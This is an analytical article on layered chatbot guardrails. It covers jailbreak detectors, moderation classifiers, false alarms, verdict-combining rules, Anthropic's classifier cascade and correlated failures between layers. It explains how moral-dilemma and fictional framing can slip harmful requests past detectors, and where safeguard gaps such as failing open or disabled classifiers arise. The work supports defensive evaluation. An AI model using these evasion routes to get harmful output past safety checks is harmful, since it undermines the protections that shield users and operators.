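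Their study also shows that the false alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. When they set MTK's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users. The perplexity check's false alarm rate rose from 5% to between 12% and 17%. OpenAI's harmless conversations are also synthetic, so a threshold that looks right in its benchmark could wrongly flag far more users than expected once the chatbot is live.

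PromptGuard is a more extreme case. It flagged half of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub, but only 0.6% of a different set of harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026). Meta has released more than one version of PromptGuard, which may explain some of the difference. JailbreakHub's harmless prompts also come from places where people trade jailbreaks, so they are probably much harder to tell apart from real jailbreaks.

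Newer guard models catch most of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, a public test set that includes harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its own model, Arbiter, caught 96.15% of the jailbreaks and another model, AprielGuard, caught 96%. AprielGuard also flagged 31% of the harmless prompts, but 97% of its flags were still correct because the test had only about one harmless prompt for every ten jailbreaks. On a public chatbot, where that ratio is more likely to be reversed, the same false alarm rate would make most of its flags wrong.

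### Why a fluent moral story can pass

None of these figures covers the moral dilemmas common in ethics classes. For example, a user might describe the captain of an overloaded lifeboat, who must either put one passenger overboard or let everyone drown, and ask what the captain should do. The story contains death but no attempt to manipulate the model, so a jailbreak detector should let it through, and each design probably would.

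The prefix and suffix check doesn't flag the story, because all of it is readable English. If the perplexity is 20, the length check flags the story only when its length exceeds 20 × 89.79, or about 1,796. A few sentences will pass. A much longer version might be flagged, but for its length and fluency, so a long story about a picnic could be flagged too.

The embedding classifier's verdict depends on whether the story resembles the jailbreaks in its training data. Many public jailbreaks order the model to play a character without rules. The lifeboat story has no such wording, and its embedding is probably closer to that of a philosophy exercise than to that of any public jailbreak.

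A language-model judge would check for an attempt to get around the rules. The user hasn't told the model to ignore its instructions or play an unfiltered character. OpenAI's list includes fictional framing, but only when the fiction is used to justify restricted content, and an opinion about the captain's duty is not restricted. The judge should therefore answer that this is not a jailbreak attempt.

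A story can have all these features and still serve as adversarial framing for a harmful request. Perplexity can't distinguish it from a harmless story, because both are fluent. An embedding classifier might, if its training data included similar stories labeled as jailbreaks. A language-model judge has the best chance, because it can consider what the user finally asks for and whether the story is there to excuse it.

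But OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* warns that a language model used as a guardrail has the same vulnerabilities as the main model, so one manipulative text might get past both. For example, a moral argument that gets the chatbot to answer could also lead the judge to classify the request as reasonable.

Showing the judge more of the conversation doesn't clearly help. OpenAI notes that language models become easier to jailbreak as a conversation grows, because the extra text dilutes their instructions. Some of its customers therefore check only the latest message. This keeps a long, confusing history out of the judge's input, but it also hides jailbreak attempts that build up over several turns, which the ten-turn window is meant to catch.

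OpenAI advises combining language-model guardrails with fixed rules or more traditional machine learning. A perplexity check or a random forest doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't change its verdict by writing instructions in the prompt. But a fluent story with no familiar attack wording contains very few of the signals these methods use.

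## How the two verdicts are combined in a working system

An application that runs both checks usually blocks a request if either one flags it. Microsoft treats jailbreak detection as one more category in Azure's filter, which by default blocks a request flagged in any category. In OpenAI's library, too, a single triggered check raises the exception.

This rule suits checks with different purposes, since each must be able to block requests that the other should pass. The drawback is that users face false alarms from both checks.

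### Other ways to combine the verdicts

An operator could instead block only when both checks flag a request, average the two scores, or send disagreements to a stronger model or a person. The table applies each rule to four requests with invented scores. The thresholds are 0.5 for moderation, 0.7 for jailbreak detection, and 0.5 for the average.

| Request | Moderation | Jailbreak | Either | Both | Average | Review disagreements |
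|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question about shoplifting | 0.90 | 0.05 | Block | Pass | Pass | Review |
| Python question in a no-rules role-play | 0.05 | 0.90 | Block | Pass | Pass | Review |
| Shoplifting question in the same role-play | 0.85 | 0.95 | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Shoplifting question in a subtle story | 0.45 | 0.65 | Pass | Pass | Block | Pass |

Blocking a request only when both the moderation check and the jailbreak check flag it reduces false alarms, because both would have to be wrong about the same harmless request. But it leaves harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak to the model's refusal training. This might suit an operator who trusts the model's refusals and wants guardrails only against jailbreaks.

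Averaging the two scores catches the subtle story, which falls just short of both thresholds, but lets the plain question through. An operator could catch both by using the average in addition to the "either" rule. Averaging also requires the scores to be on a common scale. OpenAI calibrates its moderation scores as probabilities, whereas the jailbreak judge just outputs a confidence score, so 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from the other.

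Reviewing disagreements works best when they are rare. A stronger model can settle one in a few seconds, but a person usually can't while the user waits. Review also doesn't help with the subtle story, because both checks reach the same wrong verdict.

### Parallel and sequential checks

The jailbreak check is often slow enough for users to notice. OpenAI reports a median time of about 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 3.0 seconds with GPT-4.1. One check in twenty takes longer than 2.1 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 4.2 seconds with GPT-4.1. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both take more than 7 seconds, although neither did better than GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's benchmark. Leaving out the written reason cuts the median time by 40% on average.

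Suppose moderation takes 0.3 seconds and the jailbreak check takes 1.5. Together they take 1.8 seconds if they run one after the other and 1.5 if they run in parallel. If the main model starts at the same time as the checks and needs 4 seconds to answer, the checks add no delay. But many chatbots display an answer as the model writes it. The developer then has to hold back the first words until the checks finish or let users read text that the checks might still block.

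Running the checks in sequence saves little money under the "either" rule. If moderation flags 200 of 10,000 requests, the jailbreak detector still has to check the other 9,800. A cascade saves far more because it runs the expensive check only on the 200 requests that the cheap one flagged. Anything the cheap check passes never reaches the expensive one, so the operator has to set the cheap check's threshold low enough to catch nearly every harmful request.

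A cascade needs two checks that look for the same thing. If the jailbreak detector examined only what the moderation classifier flagged, it would miss any jailbreak that hid its harmful subject from that classifier.

The order also affects what text each check can use. A check that runs before the main model can use only the request and earlier turns. One that runs afterwards can compare the answer with the request, but only after the operator has paid to generate that answer.

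### A jailbreak flag with every category "safe"

Azure reports each check in its own field, so a developer can see which one blocked a request. Gavranović (2025), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, gives an example from an assistant that sends scheduled reports. The user had turned on daily reports and then turned them off. When the user asked to turn them on again for the 10th of each month, Azure blocked the request with these results:

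| Field | Result | Blocked the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Severity: safe | No |
| Self-harm | Severity: safe | No |
| Sexual | Severity: safe | No |
| Violence | Severity: safe | No |
| Jailbreak | Detected: true | Yes |

The error message referred only to Azure's content management policy, so a developer who logged it without the separate fields might have looked for violence or hate in a request about a calendar.

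Gavranović called the prompt benign and said that the same conversation sometimes went through. The messages he posted do look benign, but the application also sent system prompts and other context that he didn't post, so readers of the thread couldn't check the full text that Azure had flagged.

A Microsoft moderator suggested that this hidden context might contain suspicious wording, and that "enable", "disable" or a recurring date could look like part of a jailbreak. He also said that detection is probabilistic, which would explain the varying results. He hadn't seen the full text either, so these were only possible causes.

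His most useful suggestion was to log exactly what the application sends to Azure. He also proposed deleting words such as "ignore" and "override" from earlier messages, which could change the meaning of a user's message and remove evidence of a real attack. His sample code retries a blocked request once. If the detector catches an attack 90% of the time and the two tries are independent, retrying raises the chance that the attack gets through from 10% to 19%.

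A single disagreement doesn't show which check is right, but a log of many disagreements can help. If jailbreak flags without a content flag cluster around the scheduling feature, the application's own prompts may be causing them. If most content flags without a jailbreak flag come from history students, the threshold for violence may be too strict. Some jailbreak flags will be on harmful requests that moderation missed, so someone still has to read a sample. Harmful requests that both checks passed won't appear in the log, because the checks agreed on them.

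### Losing a layer without noticing

A sudden drop in one check's flags may mean the check has stopped working. Under the "either" rule, the application then depends on the other check and the model's refusals, but looks the same to its users.

Anthropic, Claude's developer, had a failure of this kind for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological-weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting also switched off logging, so there was no record of flags to review.

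Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another Claude model, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic said that discovering the gap made it more likely that similar gaps existed elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, thezvi (2026) writes that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may have found a route where they weren't running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

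A smaller configuration mistake can also disable a check. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that developers who call a model through certain functions must put tags around the user's words so that the filter doesn't flag the developer's own instructions as an attack. Without the tags, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks. AWS also offers a "Detect (no action)" setting, which reports attacks but lets them through. This is useful during a trial, but a developer might forget to change it before launch.

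When a check crashes or its service is down, the application can let the request continue (fail open) or block it (fail closed). OpenAI's library fails open by default. Users soon complain when a chatbot fails closed, because it stops answering, but a failure that lets everything through can go unnoticed for months. If both checks must flag a request before the application blocks it, the application can't block anything while one check is failing open.

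Microsoft recommends sending a test prompt that should trigger the filter. An operator could do this every day for each check, but the tests have to cover every route that real requests take. A test through Anthropic's public service wouldn't have revealed the gap on its feedback platforms.

A check can also work correctly but cover only one side of the conversation. By default, Azure checks both requests and answers for violence but looks for jailbreaks only in requests. If the detector misses a jailbreak, moderation can still examine the answer, but only for the harms on its list.

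### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's first system against jailbreaks, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the model's output and another to check the input for attempts to get around the output check. Anthropic says the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but used 23.7% more compute. Testers later found that some attacks could still succeed when each classifier saw only the input or only the output.

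*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic developed next. The researchers started with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together as the model writes. It performed better in tests but needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so they turned to a cascade.

The cascade starts with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the numbers inside Claude as it processes text. Claude already computes these numbers, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example with Google's Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

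If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The scores are logits, so a positive score means an estimated probability of harm above 50%, and a negative score means one below 50%. Suppose the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier gives −1.0. The final score is 0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × (−1.0), or 0.65. With a threshold of 0, the system would block the exchange, even though the classifier alone would have passed it.

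Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. A probe that refused requests by itself at that threshold would have been far too strict for ordinary use.

Paid testers also attacked this system and three earlier designs. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

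| System | Computing cost relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost reduction is large and convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for its original system, but the separate classifiers in this comparison had a rate of only 0.073%. Adding the probe raised the rate slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives 0.036% because it describes the cascade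 without a probe.

The evidence for better protection is also weaker than it appears in the table. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous cascade's rate, they would have expected 1.7, with a 48% chance of finding one or none by a simple Poisson calculation. The final system may be safer, but this test can't establish that.

In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on all eight questions. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the previous cascade either, but experts outside the programme did.

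The probe and the classifier both screen for the same weapons-related harm. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with systems at OpenAI that first check the topic using little compute, then run a more compute-intensive classifier only on dangerous subjects. They also found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This may explain why the combination worked well, even though both parts were trained on similar data.

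Anthropic has since changed what happens after a request is flagged. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes a system in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests to Fable 5. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 0.05% of requests, because one session can contain many requests.

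The change caused some false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but said the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

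Anthropic has also added a check that runs after Claude answers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude assesses each conversation and gives it a priority for human review. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the check doesn't block anything itself. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Neither figure includes harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

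## A trolley-problem prompt that only the moderation layer flags

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Suppose a user retells it to a chatbot and then asks for practical help with a violent act that the story presents as the lesser evil. The moderation classifier flags the prompt for violence, but the jailbreak detector passes it. The application blocks the prompt because it blocks anything that either layer flags.

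This case is hypothetical, but researchers have documented that moral dilemmas can jailbreak some language models. The classifier may have flagged the prompt for reasons that have little to do with what the user wanted, even though the result looks like successful defence in depth, with one layer stopping a request that another let through.

An operator might never notice that the jailbreak detector misses a prompt like this. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide that builds an assistant for a private equity firm, includes a policy with both checks. The policy turns on all 13 moderation categories and keeps the jailbreak detector's default model and threshold. Moderation runs in the preflight stage, so a flag there would stop the prompt before it reached the jailbreak detector, and the operator would see only the block. To find the detector's miss, someone has to run both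 checks on the same text, as OpenAI's testing software does.

The same policy also filters out anything unrelated to private equity, so it would presumably block any trolley problem, harmful or not. This case matters more for a general-purpose chatbot, where people have good reasons to ask about ethics.

### Why the pass counts as a miss

Unlike a plain request for help with violence, the trolley prompt should be caught by the jailbreak detector. OpenAI's detector looks for, among other things, "appeals to exceptional circumstances to justify restricted output." The trolley prompt is such an appeal because hurting someone, which is normally wrong, would save five people in the story.

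The definition also requires that the prompt seek restricted output. After the lifeboat story, the user asked only for an opinion, but here the user wants practical help with violence, which nearly any operator would prohibit. The detector's failure to flag this prompt is therefore a false negative.

In a borderline case, a user might mention the trolley problem and then make an unrelated violent request. If the user doesn't use the trolley problem to justify the request, the detector could reasonably treat it as a plain request, not a jailbreak, and leave it to the moderation layer.

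How bad the miss is depends on the confidence the judge returned. If it was 0.65, lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch the prompt. A confidence of 0.05 would mean the judge rated a jailbreak very unlikely, and no sensible threshold would catch the prompt.

Some missed jailbreaks result from the detector's threshold, which an operator can change in a minute. In a test in OpenAI's guide with eight jailbreaks and eight harmless prompts, the detector missed two jailbreaks at a threshold of 0.95 and caught all eight at 0.90, with no false alarms at either setting. OpenAI had deliberately set the first threshold too high to demonstrate a tool that adjusts it automatically, and 16 prompts are too few to recommend 0.90 to anyone else.

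### Three explanations for the flag

The simplest explanation is that the classifier detected the harmful request despite the story around it, as its developer intended.

The classifier may instead have reacted to the deaths in the story. In that case the flag would be accurate, because OpenAI's violence category makes no exception for thought experiments, but the classifier might have flagged the prompt whatever the user asked for.

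The score may also have been only just above the threshold. The story and the request might each have contributed a little, and slightly different wording might have passed. Either of the other explanations could still be true, because this one concerns the margin more than the cause.

A classifier that detects a request for help with a violent crime should presumably give high scores to both "violence" and "illicit/violent". If only "violence" is high, the story is the more likely cause. This is weak evidence, though, because a classifier doesn't always follow its category definitions.

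The classifier's policy can also help explain a flag. Llama Guard's definition of violent crimes doesn't cover a story merely because someone dies in it, so a flag from that model would suggest that the request itself triggered it.

The results in *Some Safety and Security tests using LlamaGuard 4 12B and PromptGuard2* (2025), a community article about two of Meta's models, suggest that Llama Guard 4 can distinguish a violent subject from a harmful request. The author ran the model three times on 2,087 plain questions covering violent crimes, sex-related crimes and self-harm. It flagged none of the safe questions, even though some of them, judging by their labels, were on related subjects. But it missed between 21% and 22% of the unsafe ones. The questions were synthetic, and the author warns that they may contain errors.

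Jailbreak detectors can also flag a prompt for the wrong reason. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's newer jailbreak detector, flagged 37 of the same questions as jailbreaks, but 36 of those were plain unsafe requests. The author acknowledges that a few might pass for very simple hypothetical scenarios, but thinks it more likely that the model's training data contained many jailbreaks with unsafe requests inside them and few standalone unsafe requests. If so, the model has partly learned to detect harmful content. If it had flagged the trolley prompt, an operator would have had to work out whether the framing or the violence had triggered it.

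Readers can easily credit a block to the wrong check. In one demonstration, OpenAI asks the private equity assistant whether it has sensitive information about OpenAI. The application blocks the question and reports a prompt injection (an attempt to slip new instructions to the model). But the code prints this message whichever check fires, and the policy has no check dedicated to prompt injection. A later demonstration also labels a question about the system prompts as prompt injection, but its output shows that the filter for questions unrelated to private equity fired.

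### A comparison of four inputs

An operator can find out why the classifier flagged the trolley prompt by comparing its results for the original prompt, the story alone, the request alone, and the story with a harmful but nonviolent request, such as one for help with fraud. The table shows what to expect from OpenAI's classifier under each explanation.

| Input | It recognised the request | It reacted to the deaths | It scored just above the threshold |
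|---|---|---|---|
| Story with violent request | Flag | Flag for violence | Flag, but some rewordings pass |
| Story alone, with an ethics question | Pass | Flag for violence | Probably pass |
| Violent request alone | Flag | Pass, if only the story mattered | Could go either way |
| Story with fraud request | Flag for illicit advice | Flag for violence | Probably pass for violence |

The story alone is the most useful input because a classifier that detects the request should pass the story, while one that reacts to the deaths should flag it. With the fraud request, either classifier could return a flag, so the operator has to check the category.

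Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the inputs get these invented scores for violence:

| Input | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with violent request | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Story alone | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Violent request alone | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Story with fraud request | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.35 |

Classifier A detected the request, and the story lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.81, too little to matter. Classifier B responded to the story, and adding the violent request raised its score by only 0.03. Classifier C flagged the full prompt by a margin of 0.03 but would not have flagged either part alone.

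Real results may be less clear. If the story alone scored 0.72 and the request alone 0.86, either could have triggered the flag. The classifier would then probably catch the same request in a different story, but it would also flag harmless questions about trolleys.

The inputs also have to be comparable. A story with no request is an odd thing to send to a chatbot, so the story-only version should end with a genuine ethics question. Removing the story makes the text much shorter, which might itself affect the score. Replacing the story with a harmless one of the same length, with no deaths, would help rule that out.

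Four texts are also so few that one word in one story could account for the whole result. An operator could instead write 10 trolley stories, 10 violent requests and 10 fraud requests, then test the stories alone, the violent requests alone, and every pairing of a story with a request, which makes 220 texts. This takes little compute because only the classifier has to run.

Rewording a flagged prompt is most useful for detecting a narrow margin. A developer who relies on OpenAI's own flags may not know the threshold, in which case they can't tell from a score of 0.53 how close the text came to passing. If five of 20 harmless rewordings pass, the margin is small.

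The same inputs can test the jailbreak detector, which should flag both combinations and pass the story alone and the request alone. It has already missed the story with the violent request. If it also misses the fraud version, it probably has trouble with this kind of framing in general. If it catches the fraud version, the earlier miss may have more to do with the wording of the original request.

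### Who else the flag would stop

A philosophy student might paste in the trolley problem and ask what Kant would have said about diverting the trolley. Classifier A would let the question through, but Classifier B would block it, along with most other questions about the trolley problem, because the student's prompt describes the same deaths.

Raising the threshold wouldn't help much. Classifier B gives the story 0.78 with an ethics question and 0.81 with a violent request, so only a threshold between those two scores would separate the student from the other user. Ordinary differences in wording would probably shift the scores by more than that gap. Classifier A gives the same two prompts 0.15 and 0.81, so any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 would separate them. A classifier that catches the violent request because of the story therefore also flags the ethics question, and the operator can't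 easily fix that by changing the threshold.

It also protects against less than it seems to. Classifier B would flag a fraud request inside the trolley story because the story involves deaths, but a moral dilemma can instead be about debts or a broken promise. The jailbreak detector should catch adversarial framing whatever the subject, but it has already missed one moral dilemma, so a fraud request in a dilemma without deaths might get past both.

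If the classifier recognised the request, it is more likely to recognise fraud too, provided fraud is on its list of categories. Fraud seems to be on OpenAI's list but not on Azure's.

An operator who thinks the reason for a flag doesn't matter as long as the application blocks the harmful request could find some support in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. The essay argues that misuse detection is a general task and shouldn't be split into isolated ones such as jailbreak resistance and content moderation, since a chatbot needs protection from all kinds of harmful content, including new ones. In the hypothetical case, the violent request did fail. But the essay also holds that a reliable system must have a low false alarm rate, and Classifier B would raise many false alarms in any ethics class.

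Combining the layers' results makes it harder to tell which layer flagged a sample. *RealHarm* (2025) tested 10 moderation systems on a collection of real failures of language model applications. If a system came with a jailbreak or prompt-injection detector, *RealHarm* ran that detector first on the user's messages and counted the sample as unsafe if the detector flagged it. This is a sensible way to score a whole system because it is close to how an application behaves when one flag is enough to block. But the combined score doesn't show how many of the detector's misses the moderation check caught.

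### What one catch can prove

One genuine case proves that the two layers don't miss exactly the same requests. It can't show how often moderation catches what the detector misses, or how strongly their failures are correlated.

Let r be the share of the detector's misses that moderation catches. One catch in one miss gives an estimate of 100%, which is obviously worth very little. An exact 95% interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly and not an approximation, shows how little. When moderation has caught all n of the misses in a sample, the upper end of the interval is 100%. The lower end is the value of r at which a perfect record would have a probability of only 2.5%:

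r^n = 0.025, so r = 0.025^(1/n).

| Detector misses, all caught by moderation | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 50 | 93% to 100% |
| 300 | 98.8% to 100% |

After one catch, moderation might catch nearly all of the detector's misses or only one in 40. After 300 catches and no misses by both layers, the upper bound on the share of the detector's misses that moderation also misses is 1.2% using the two-sided interval in the table, or 1.0% using a one-sided 95% bound.

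A better detector makes its backup harder to measure, because the operator needs more jailbreaks to collect the same number of misses. Collecting 300 misses takes about 3,000 jailbreaks if the detector misses one in ten, and about 30,000 if it misses one in a hundred.

Published tests don't always record the overlap. In OpenAI's test with 16 prompts, the detector missed two jailbreaks at the higher threshold, and moderation flagged one prompt. Moderation therefore caught either one of the detector's two misses or neither, but the log printed in the guide gives only totals, so a reader can't tell which. Even one catch in two misses would leave an interval from about 1% to 99% for the share of misses that moderation catches.

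The sample also has to be varied. *Some Safety and Security tests using LlamaGuard 4 12B and PromptGuard2* reports that Prompt Guard 2 missed five of 22 jailbreaks published in July and August 2025. The article gives no moderation verdicts for those five. If Llama Guard 4 had caught them all, the formula would give an interval from 48% to 100%, but that would be too narrow because all 22 jailbreaks contained the same question, about making an illegal drug. A classifier that recognised the question once would probably recognise it every time, so five catches would be little more evidence than one. Three hundred versions of the trolley problem would have the same weakness.

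The interval also assumes that whoever chose the prompt did so before knowing whether moderation would flag it. But people may well report a case because one layer caught what another missed, and prompts that both layers miss leave no flag to report. If nobody would have reported this prompt without the catch, the report would contain a catch whether r was 90% or 0.1%, so the case shows only that r is above zero.

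A fairer test would run the detector on a varied set of jailbreaks, then run moderation on every one the detector missed. The trolley prompt could be included, with the same weight as the others.

### Whether the model would have refused

Even when the moderation layer correctly flags a harmful prompt, it may not have prevented anything, because the model might have refused the request anyway. If moderation runs before the model, the model never answers a flagged prompt, so the operator can't check whether it would have refused.

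The operator can find out whether the model would refuse the prompt by sending it in a test environment with the guardrails off. The model has to be the one the application uses. The test of Prompt Guard 2 included only jailbreaks that had worked on DeepSeek V3, but another model might have refused all five that Prompt Guard 2 missed. The operator also has to repeat the test, because a model's answers can vary. If the model refused 19 times out of 20, the moderation flag would have made a difference about once in 20 attempts.

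Tests of whole systems can also hide this. OpenAI's guide reports that guardrails blocked all 33 attempts in an automated attack on the private equity assistant. But when no guardrail fires, another model grades the assistant's answer. A refusal would presumably count as a successful defence, so the assistant's own model may have refused some of the 33 attempts without any guardrail firing.

The model's answer to the trolley prompt could change whether the flag was right. A well-trained model might discuss Kant with the student and refuse to help the other user with violence. If the moderation classifier reacted only to the deaths in the prompt, it would block both users. The application would then be no safer than without the classifier, and the student would not get an answer.

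## How much a second layer adds: joint misses and false alarms

When the moderation classifier flags the trolley prompt, it catches one jailbreak that the jailbreak detector missed. An operator deciding whether to run both checks needs to know the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get past both.

Suppose, as an invented example, that moderation misses 20% of harmful requests with adversarial framing and the jailbreak detector misses 30% of them. The example leaves out plain harmful requests because the detector should pass those. The joint miss rate is the product of the two rates, 6%, only if the layers miss independently, meaning that a request that gets past moderation is as likely as any other to get past the detector.

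### The joint miss rate

To allow for dependence between the layers, let A be 1 if moderation misses a harmful request and 0 if it catches it, and let B be the corresponding score for the detector. The average of A over all harmful requests is moderation's miss rate, p₁, and the average of B is the detector's, p₂. The product A × B is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, J.

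The covariance of A and B measures how far they rise and fall together. It equals the average of the product minus the product of the averages, or J − p₁p₂. Dividing a covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation, and a variable that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The failure correlation φ is therefore

φ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

which rearranges to

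J = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The formula is exact for any two layers that see the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply it to jailbreak defences in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) give an older version, a product plus a covariance, for systems that detect network intrusions.

With miss rates of 20% and 30%, the square root is about 0.183, so each 0.1 increase in φ adds 1.8 percentage points to the joint miss rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 harmful requests.

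| | Independent (φ = 0) | φ = 0.4 | Largest possible φ (0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers miss | 60 | 133 | 200 |
| Only moderation misses | 140 | 67 | 0 |
| Only the detector misses | 240 | 167 | 100 |
| Both layers catch | 560 | 633 | 700 |
| **Joint miss rate** | **6%** | **13.3%** | **20%** |

Moderation alone lets through 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests. Adding the detector stops 140 of those if the two layers' misses are independent. At φ = 0.4 it stops only 67, because it misses two-thirds of the requests that moderation misses, compared with 30% of all harmful requests. At the largest possible φ it stops none of them.

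Even in that last column, moderation catches 100 requests that the detector misses, and the trolley prompt could be one of them. Such a catch is evidence that moderation adds something to the detector. For evidence that the detector adds anything to moderation, an operator would still need to find a harmful request that moderation missed and the detector caught.

### Why φ has a ceiling

A φ of 1 would mean that both layers miss exactly the same requests. That's impossible if one misses 200 and the other 300, because at least 100 of the detector's misses must be requests that moderation catches. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. Putting J = p₁ into the formula, where p₁ is the smaller rate, gives the ceiling:

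φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))) = √(0.2 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.76.

The ceiling on φ is 1 only when the miss rates are equal, and it falls as they move apart, so a low φ can be misleading. If moderation missed only 2% of harmful requests and the detector still missed 30%, the ceiling would be 0.22. A φ of 0.2 might then look reassuring, but the joint miss rate would be 1.9%, barely better than moderation's 2%. Reporting φ as a share of its ceiling therefore helps, especially when comparing pairs of layers with different miss rates.

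φ can also be negative, which means that each layer tends to catch what the other misses. With miss rates of 20% and 30%, the lowest possible value is about −0.33, at which no request gets past both.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, proposes a more intuitive unit for the same information. The paper studies checks on the actions of AI agents, which are programs that can do things such as delete a database. It asks how many independent layers would produce the joint miss rate that the real ones produce. Each imaginary layer misses a share g of harmful requests, where g is the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. For two layers, g = √(p₁p₂). A number n of such layers would together miss gⁿ, and setting this equal to J gives

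n = ln J / ln g.

In the example, g is √(0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.245. At φ = 0.4,

n = ln 0.133 / ln 0.245 ≈ 1.43.

The operator's two layers give the protection of 1.43 independent ones (n = 1.43). The floor for n is ln 0.2 / ln 0.245, or 1.14, which occurs at the largest possible φ, when the detector adds nothing. It exceeds 1 because moderation is better than the average of the two layers. The second layer's contribution is therefore measured from 1.14, so it isn't worth 0.43 of a layer, and 1.43 is about a third of the way from the floor to 2. Yang reports the floor next to each result for this reason.

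The logarithms also make the loss look larger than a simple count does. The detector stops 67 of moderation's 200 misses, nearly half of the 140 it would stop if the misses were independent. The count is the better measure for an operator estimating how many harmful requests a layer would stop. The number of equivalent layers is more useful for comparing pairs whose miss rates differ.

Neither n nor φ measures how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of harmful requests have an n of 2 but let 81% through, while two layers that both miss the same 1% have an n of 1 and let only that 1% through.

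### Requests that are hard for every layer

Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots had guardrails. For critical programs, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, some companies had separate teams write two or more versions, hoping the versions wouldn't fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the results.

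In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, though some were less reliable than some single versions.

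Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions might fail independently on each particular input, so that both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

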